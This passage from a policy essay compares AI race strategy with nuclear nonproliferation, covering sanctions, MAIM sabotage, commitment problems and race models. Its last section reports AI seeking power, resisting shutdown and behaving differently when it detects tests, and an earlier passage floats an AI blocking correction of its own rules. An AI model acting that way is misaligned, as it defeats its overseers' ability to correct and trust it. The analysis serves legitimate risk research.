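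In Coe and Vaynman's model, some states want the bomb whatever others do, and only coercion can stop them. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily. The superpowers must also act together, because if the United States punished a country for seeking the bomb while the Soviet Union protected it, the Soviet Union would gain an ally and the punishment would fail. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the superpowers agreed to it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states. They conclude that the nonproliferation regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

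Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s but still hoped to benefit from arming selected allies. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China became much harder to manage once they had their own bombs or were close to having them.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Labrosse's forum, doubts this. He puts more weight on the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both governments want to stabilise Europe, and on Moscow's fear of a West German bomb. In the late 1960s, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

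On either explanation, the United States needed its rival's help. It was still well ahead in 1967, with about 31,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 8,000, which gives Aschenbrenner some support. But this lead no longer protected American cities, and Washington couldn't on its own have stopped other countries from turning to the Soviet Union for supplies and protection. China could be a similar alternative in AI.

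The cooperation was also unreliable. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear-armed India might help balance China. The Carter administration objected to Pakistan's weapons programme but set the matter aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it wanted Pakistan's help. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the whole system.

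### How Washington restrained its friends

The United States had its clearest successes in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons among states that depended on it. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015), a historical study of American policy since 1945, argues that stopping the spread of the bomb was a central aim of US strategy in its own right. Washington used treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and even preventive military action, and applied them to friends as well as enemies. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit American pressure and persuasion with moving West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan away from nuclear weapons.

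In the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from South Korea, the South Korean government began a secret nuclear weapons programme. It arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to hold up finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. It relied on American protection that it couldn't easily replace, and that protection gave it an alternative to having its own bomb.

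Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tests whether this was part of a wider pattern, using a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that sanctions failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting them. States that relied heavily on the United States held back because they saw the risk of sanctions, so the governments that went ahead and were sanctioned were isolated ones. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed would therefore suggest that sanctions hardly ever work.

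According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller attributes the change to a US policy, dating from 1976, that made American military and economic support conditional on forgoing the bomb. The drop alone can't prove this, because other things also changed, including the NPT's growing membership. But states that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain, which fits Miller's explanation. Reviewers for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic review forum, found the evidence on sanctions convincing.

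Nuclear fuel also gave the United States leverage. Until the mid-1970s, the United States supplied most of the enriched uranium for power reactors outside the communist countries. In 1974 it stopped accepting new orders because its plants were fully booked, and it lost some of its leverage as customers turned to European and Soviet suppliers. It could lose leverage over AI chips in the same way if American export rules or a shortage encouraged other countries to find a new source.

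Even some close partners, namely Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, built bombs despite American objections. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose research is discussed in Maddux and Labrosse's forum, show that the United States then asked these governments not to test or reveal their weapons. That limited the damage, since an open test might have encouraged neighbours to build their own.

These findings support a modest version of Aschenbrenner's claim. A leading state with allies, money and supplies to withhold can keep many states from starting a dangerous programme. But China started its AI programme long ago, doesn't depend on American protection, and increasingly makes its own chips. It looks much more like the cases where Miller finds that sanctions failed.

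### Can a nuclear advantage force a state to obey?

Telling a rival to stop its AI research would be a compellent threat, meaning one intended to change what the other side is already doing. A deterrent threat is intended only to keep it from starting something. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded.

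*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that in a set of 210 threats, nuclear states succeeded ten times, or 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. This implies that nuclear states made about 50 threats, of which about 16 would have succeeded at the non-nuclear rate. The data give no sign that the bomb helps, but the difference between ten and 16 is small enough to be chance, so they don't show that it hurts.

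Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats succeeded 16% of the time when only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, compared with 33% for threats by non-nuclear states. This is the closest statistical evidence on the value of a nuclear monopoly. They counted the nuclear states' threats whether or not anyone mentioned the weapons, because many scholars believe that a nuclear arsenal gives a state leverage even when the state doesn't mention it.

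Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that a military threat is believable when the state making it can take what it wants by force, or can punish a refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy territory that an attacker might want, and using them over anything short of survival would do the attacker enormous political damage. This explanation may not apply to superintelligence. If the leading state could use it to disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone, that state could punish a refusal with fairly little harm to itself.

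Other researchers dispute the finding. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, which CNAS (2014) sets beside Sechser and Fuhrmann's work, Matthew Kroenig concludes that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents are more likely to win crises. A post defending this result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that it holds both for all states and for nuclear-armed states alone. The two studies measure different outcomes, because a state can win a crisis by blocking another state's demand, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change.

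Some results also depend on how researchers classify a crisis. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the reviewer Kyle Beardsley questions the choice of which state to call the challenger. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, the challenger could seem to be Moscow, which placed missiles in Cuba, or Washington, which demanded their removal. Beardsley also points out that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort comparisons with states without them.

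In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that when a crisis develops slowly, a weak or uncommitted state can back down early. The states that remain are evenly matched, so the size of their arsenals won't predict the winner. But if a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to back down, and a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time.

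If the United States suddenly revealed a superintelligence, the situation would be closer to the surprise case, because China would have entered the dispute without knowing how far behind it was. If China had instead watched the American lead grow for years, it would have had time to hide its missiles, find allies and decide what it would fight over, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's disappointing figures would be a better guide.

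### When the leader gave safety technology away

The United States has also spread nuclear safety practices without threatening other countries. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Later that year, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it. Helping the Soviet Union prevent an unauthorised launch would also protect Americans.

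Washington wasn't always willing to share its nuclear weapon locks. When China asked about them in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but held back its own lock technology. Yet in the 1990s, American and Russian scientists worked closely to secure Russia's warheads and plutonium.

"Keep your enemies safer", a 2024 article by Jeffrey Ding that compares cases of this kind, attributes the difference to the technology as well as to political will. The early locks were simple, and a rival could benefit from the general idea. Later locks were part of the warhead's design, so useful help would have required the two sides to discuss how their weapons worked, which they could do only if their scientists already trusted one another. American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to build that trust in 1988, when they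 measured explosions together at each other's test sites.

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China was shorter and more fragile. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that scientific cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s. The United States was ahead in every nuclear field, and China was eager to learn. Contacts between their weapons laboratories began in 1994 and collapsed within a few years amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American nuclear-risk organisation, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work. Experts still meet, most recently in July 2026.

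RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI. It recommends starting expert contacts early, because later cooperation may depend on them. It also warns that technical help with safety could make Chinese AI more capable, so managing risks and reporting incidents may be safer subjects. The warning is reasonable, because a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

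This is imitation, the least coercive of the four routes to compliance. A leader can use it well because it often encounters a danger first and has a solution to share. But Moscow could adopt locks on its nuclear weapons without losing any military strength, whereas Beijing would have to make a real sacrifice to accept a rule against automated AI research.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour Aschenbrenner's argument. In 1946 the United States had only a few bombs and no other means of disarming the Soviet Union. If superintelligence were as powerful as he expects, the leader would have a far greater advantage than Truman had, and the failure of the Baruch Plan would be weak evidence about what that leader could achieve. The leader would also have more to offer other countries, because advanced AI could help with almost any kind of work,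 while nuclear technology gave America's partners electricity and some medical uses.

It may also be easier to attach conditions to the supply of AI than to that of nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, where a few companies make something that everyone needs. They also suggest that developers could keep advanced models on their own computers and let customers use them only over the internet. A supplier could then cut off a customer who broke the rules, which Canada couldn't do to India because India already had the reactor.

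Other differences make nonproliferation harder for AI. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A thief who stole a model's weights could run the model within days on chips already in place. Only specialists handle nuclear materials, while billions of people may use AI on ordinary devices.

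States could sign the NPT without much economic loss, because they could have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as a deep but narrow technology that transformed war and changed little else, and they expect AI to be both deep and broad. The same model might design medicines, run factories and plan attacks. A state that accepted a limit on its best models could lose economic growth as well as military power, so it would want much more in return than South Korea did.

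Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. America's promise to defend South Korea and West Germany gave them a substitute for nuclear weapons. The United States could perhaps promise to protect its allies with superintelligence, but China would hardly accept such a promise from the state it was trying to catch up with.

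Finally, the nuclear regime took almost 23 years to build, from the first American test to the opening of the NPT for signature. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, the same amount of technical change would take about two years and four months. Negotiating the treaty's final text alone took longer than that, from the first American draft in August 1965 to the summer of 1968.

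## Would rivals wait, and could they trust the leader's offer?

If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and an intelligence explosion takes one, a follower can't count on the treaty to protect it. It might do better to sabotage the leader's project while it still can. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts a "limited window" in which states will have a big incentive to disable one another's superintelligence data centres, before somebody builds missile defences or drone swarms that leave everyone else permanently behind. For his plan to work, China must refrain from sabotage during that window and then trust a promise from a state that has already beaten it.

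### Why a follower might attack

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too, and all may end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because the same data centre can design medicines or weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

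A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Some German generals favoured war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to be too strong for them within a few years. States have attacked weapons programmes for the same reason. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither target had nuclear weapons, though, and governments have sometimes chosen not to attack even weaker states. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

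Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to end the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something as apparently harmless as training a model. Here they draw on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what makes preventive war more or less likely.

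A government might think differently if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion happening. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner compares Taiwan's position to that of Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been under the city.

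The United States could also fall behind. Rendall and colleagues count this as a separate danger of racing, because only one state can win and it may not be the one that started the race. China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. If China then pulled ahead, the United States would have to decide whether to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that sabotage by rivals would prevent any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

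They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. The rival can dominate everyone else if it stays in control, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone, including the state that built it. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with quiet methods and use more violent ones only if those fail.

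| Stage | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and hack their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data or weights, make chips fail more often, recruit insiders |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, disable cooling systems or power plants |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

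Covert sabotage could be hard to recognise. Large training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a disappointing model might result from bad luck or from interference by a foreign intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't set a precise trigger for sabotage. It argues that a state should expect sabotage as soon as any rival believes the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. The most obvious candidate is fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". The paper proposes leaving consumer AI services alone, and it calls for governments to agree in advance on which projects are dangerous and how each side would respond.

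The leader would struggle to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and harder to expand, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or bribe the people inside. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would also put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

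If MAIM worked, the leading state's rivals, rather than the leader itself, would set the most important safety norm by threatening to sabotage anyone who tried to build superintelligence alone. They could also use this threat to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements and don't expect it to last for decades.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

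In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

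A six-month delay would remove most of a seven-month lead if China kept developing its own AI in the meantime. But Delaney thinks the United States would probably retaliate in that case. He expects it to be more willing to slow down if China does too.

Critics of MAIM point out that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. The leading state could add a few more chips or automate a little more research each month, and no single step would seem worth a war. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still work. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show what it objects to.

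A follower must also find the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, answers that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and need little encouragement to do more. That is surely true, but an eager agency can still miss the important project. Tens of thousands of older chips would be enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so an ordinary-looking commercial data centre could house a training run of that size. The leader could also spread training across several sites.

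There is so much more compute for research that it is harder to hide, but also harder to destroy. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, China would have to destroy about 89% of American compute to make the two countries equal. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, China would have to destroy about 71% of the lab's chips to make the two labs equal, and the US government could replace them with other companies' chips. An attack on one or two data centres might delay a particular model, but it wouldn't remove the American advantage.

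Rivals may also have little time to respond. Delaney thinks China could probably respond to an intelligence explosion that lasted months or years, but might be surprised by a sudden breakthrough. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, six weeks would bring more than a year of progress. In those six weeks, spies would have to notice the acceleration, analysts would have to work out what it meant, and leaders would have to decide whether to risk a war. If the explosion were slow enough for all this, China might decide that it could catch up and had no need to attack.

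Sabotage could also lead to a larger war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In reply, AI Frontiers' defence of MAIM describes sabotage as self-defence, since a bid for dominance can itself count as an act of war. Each government would presumably choose the description that suited it, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese missile strike on its territory as self-defence. Delaney and his co-author Peter Wildeford are also sceptical (Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*).

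*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is more favourable to deterrence, because mutual sabotage would slow both states down, whereas a race encourages each to speed up. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

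The leader must secure its computers to stop rivals from stealing its models, but better security also leaves those rivals fewer peaceful ways to stop it. Delaney mentions that a supporter of MAIM might even advise American labs not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner would strongly object, because he wants the labs locked down immediately.

Some researchers propose reducing the temptation to attack instead of relying on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry better able to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Frelinger and Mueller think much of the danger comes from the belief that the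 first state to reach advanced AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If so, speeches about winning AI permanently make an attack a little more likely, whether or not the speaker is right. In "Racing toward clarity", a chapter in the same RAND volume as Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence, Sarah Kreps instead suggests that faster development could improve stability by shortening the dangerous period of uncertainty.

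### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence generally assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that they are reasons not to race. If they are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its survival and has a strong reason to stop it by force.

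China could attack without starting an all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would also want to keep the war limited. China might see such an attack as less dangerous than permanent defeat, but it would have to act before the superintelligence was ready.

They think a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win. Aschenbrenner's plan would remove all three protections. He wants to offer China a deal once the American victory is clear, so China would have to understand superintelligence, know about the American project and realise that it had lost.

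He could reply that an attack would be hopeless by then. That is possible, but much of the American advantage would still be inside data centres, and the interceptors and drones that might protect them would take longer to build. If China saw that it was losing before those defences were ready, it would have both a reason and an opportunity to attack.

One weakness in this argument is that a government needs more certainty to attack a rival than to race it. A government might spend $100 billion on chips if it saw a 10% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, but it would hardly start a war with a nuclear power on that basis. This may be why the United States and China can compete today without bombing each other's data centres. The argument applies only when a follower becomes nearly certain that it is about to lose everything, and Aschenbrenner wants China to have that certainty.

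Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to race. They think the situation resembles a trust dilemma more than a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which cooperation fails. To see the difference, suppose each government scores the outcomes from 1 to 4.

| Outcome for a government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
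| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a government a better score whatever the other does. In the trust dilemma, racing alone scores worse than mutual restraint, because even the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war. With these scores, a government in the trust dilemma should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that the other will.

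Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also think that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would probably reject the scores in the right-hand column and rank racing alone above mutual restraint, because he thinks a large American lead would make AI safer and protect democracy. The disagreement is therefore about both how dangerous winning would be and whether China can be trusted.

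### Could China believe the American offer?

Under Aschenbrenner's deal, the United States would agree not to interfere with China and to share benefits if China accepted safety norms. But a state strong enough to dictate these terms could also break them.

Fearon described this commitment problem in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states can both prefer a peaceful settlement and still fight, because one of them will soon be able to break it.

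Suppose, for example, that the United States and China are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought a war today, each side would lose 50 to the damage and have an even chance of winning the whole 1,000. Each can therefore expect 450 from fighting. An equal split would give each 500, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose that after the first year the United States becomes almost certain to win any war. China would then have to accept whatever it was offered. If China expects to get nothing from the second year on, peace is worth only 50, and it does better to attack now. Even if the United States gave China the full 100 in the first year, peace would still be worth far less than 450.

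China will wait if it trusts the United States enough. In this example, it must be at least 89% sure that the United States will keep sharing equally. The next table shows how this figure changes if war is more costly, or if China sees only a 50% chance that the American lead will become decisive. (If it doesn't, the equal split continues for all ten years.)

| Cost of war to each side | Trust needed if China is sure the lead will be decisive | Trust needed if China sees a 50% chance |
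|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 78% |
| 250 | 44% | None |

Nuclear weapons and doubt about AI both make waiting more attractive. In the bottom right-hand case, China would wait even if it were certain that the United States would break its word after gaining a decisive lead. But as an intelligence explosion became obvious, China's situation would move towards the middle column, and it would need more reassurance to keep waiting.

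China has some historical grounds for suspicion. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and it has since invaded twice. Rendall and colleagues say it isn't clear how Aschenbrenner's plan is supposed to work. As they read it, the United States must reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm China and overthrow its government at an acceptable cost.

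The terms of the deal also conflict. A promise of non-interference would normally let China run its own laboratories as it likes, but a limit on automated AI research would let the United States object to what happens inside them. China would therefore be accepting interference in AI in return for a promise that the United States would stay out of its other affairs. Once AI ran its factories and army, China might reasonably wonder who would decide which affairs counted as AI.

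The promise to share benefits is easier to believe. If the American economy grew a hundredfold, giving away 1% of its output would provide as much as the whole American economy produces today. Delaney also points out that a state able to defeat any rival might still suffer losses in doing so. It might lose trade or divert resources from its own growth, and a few surviving warheads could destroy American cities. The United States could well decide to leave China alone, but China's safety would depend on that decision.

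### How could the leader tie its own hands?

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell of the AI governance research centre GovAI and Oliver Guest of IAPS examine how the United States could reassure its rivals. They focus on a US promise not to use AI to threaten another country's survival.

They identify two difficulties with trusting an American promise. One is that superintelligence would change what the United States could gain by breaking its word, so a penalty that looks large today might later look trivial. The other is that American intentions might change, either because a new president took office or because great power changed the people who held it. The United States joined the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 under one president and left it in 2018 under the next.

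A government that makes a public promise risks its reputation if it breaks it, but that risk may not be enough to make rivals trust the promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the voters benefited. Other states normally punish a government that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it later, but this would matter much less to a country that no longer needed them.

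Spending money simply to prove good intentions wouldn't help much either, because China couldn't tell from the amount whether the leading state was peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful government would pay to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would pay even more, because avoiding war would also give it time to become dominant.

A penalty works better if the United States would suffer it only after breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest putting something valuable in escrow, which means giving it to a third party that would return it only if the United States kept its promise. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked China, the host country could destroy the chips.

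This is one of the better ideas, but the right amount is hard to choose. One trillion dollars is about 3% of American output today and would be only 0.03% if output grew a hundredfold. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack the host and China at the same time. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

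The United States could instead build AI that refuses to help conquer other countries. It could write respect for sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. But anyone with a model's weights can train many of its refusals away for little money. An AI that followed the rule might also invent a drone or a missile defence that generals could later use without any AI's cooperation, or help to build a successor that lacked the rule. Delaney suggests that the AI could block attempts to build such a successor. This would strengthen the promise, but people could never correct the rule.

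Congress could make a surprise attack harder by tightening its control over war, but how much harder would depend on the details of the law. Patell and Guest mention a 2014 bill that covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A law with those limits might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

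Patell and Guest don't think any of these measures would be enough on its own, and they consider reassurance very difficult if everyone is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which China doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. China also needs protection only until it catches up or finds another way to defend itself, so if the American lead is several months, a promise that holds for two years could be enough.

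The most convincing measures would take power away from the leader. Chips that a third country can destroy reassure China because the United States would suffer if it broke its word, but they would also make it harder for the United States to force safety norms on China. A leader that wants its rivals to trust it may therefore have to accept a more equal agreement.

### A pact before anyone knows who will win

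MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making the deal much earlier. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. As long as either could lose the race, both have a reason to protect the loser. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea, the veil of ignorance, to ask which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

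MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. This is true if each extra share matters less to the state than the one before. For example, if a state values a share at its square root, everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

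On this scale, a state with a 20% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 is also 0.20. Its rival, with an 80% chance, should accept any share above 64%. Together they need only 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If the United States took 80% and China took 20%, both would be better off than if they gambled.

Timing matters a great deal. The table shows the most the United States would give up, and the least China would accept, as an American victory becomes more likely.

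| Chance that the United States wins | Most it would give China | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 4% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 2% | 0.01% |

Aschenbrenner would make his offer near the bottom of the table. At that point China might accept very little, but the United States would have little reason to offer more. An earlier deal would give China more to lose by attacking, and so would do more to keep the peace.

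The numbers depend on governments valuing power in this way. If a government thinks 100% of the world is five times as good as 20%, the guarantee and the gamble are equally attractive, so it gains nothing from a pact. A government that cares mainly about being ahead of its rival might even prefer to gamble. But the example leaves out the chance that a race ends in war or in nobody controlling the AI, and either danger would make a pact more valuable to both sides.

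An early pact doesn't remove the commitment problem. Once the United States had won, it would have 80%, worth about 0.89, if it kept its promise and 100%, worth 1, if it broke it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner would no longer have a reason to share, so they want the agreement to be binding before the race is decided. The two governments would have to put chips in escrow, or adopt some other penalty, while each still thought it might lose and need protection.

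## Would the leader control its own AI and choose good norms?

A pact that protects the loser would do little good if the winner can't control its AI. No promise from Washington or Beijing would bind the AI, and neither government would be setting the norms. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence could put one state at the top of the international order, but an AI that escaped human control might end up there instead.

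A lead can both reduce and increase this danger. A state that is far ahead can stop to fix a problem before its rivals catch up. But staying ahead takes the same researchers, chips and time that safety work needs, and a government that has raced to build a lead may be reluctant to give up any of it by pausing.

### Why a leader could lose control

Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results. They can see what a model does, but they often don't know why. Rendall and colleagues explain that many goals could produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour in the world. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without an off switch, so an AI could resist people without hating them or even being conscious.

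AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The harder problem for a leading state is that it might not know whether it controlled its AI. The best models can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. A government could therefore wrongly announce that it had won safely after its AI passed every test.

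### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

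Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the United States is 0.2 ahead of China in capability, enmity is 0.5, and both sides know this. If the United States chose a safety level of 0.6, China could win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to China, while letting the United States win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. China would therefore choose the lower safety level, and the United States would have to lower its own to stay ahead.

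This stops when American safety falls to 0.4. China could still win with a safety level just under 0.2, but that would be worth no more to it than an American victory, which is now worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So the United States wins, but China's readiness to overtake it has made the American project much more dangerous, with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, when all competitors know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the American lead doubled to 0.4, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead makes AI safer. But if enmity doubled at the same time, the chance would return to 60%, so a state that lengthened its lead by antagonising its rival might be no safer.

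The next table gives averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated with the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

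More enmity between teams raises the danger. So does having more teams, although that can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that has no idea where it stands gains little by taking risks. The United States and China can't be completely ignorant, though, because both can read benchmark scores.

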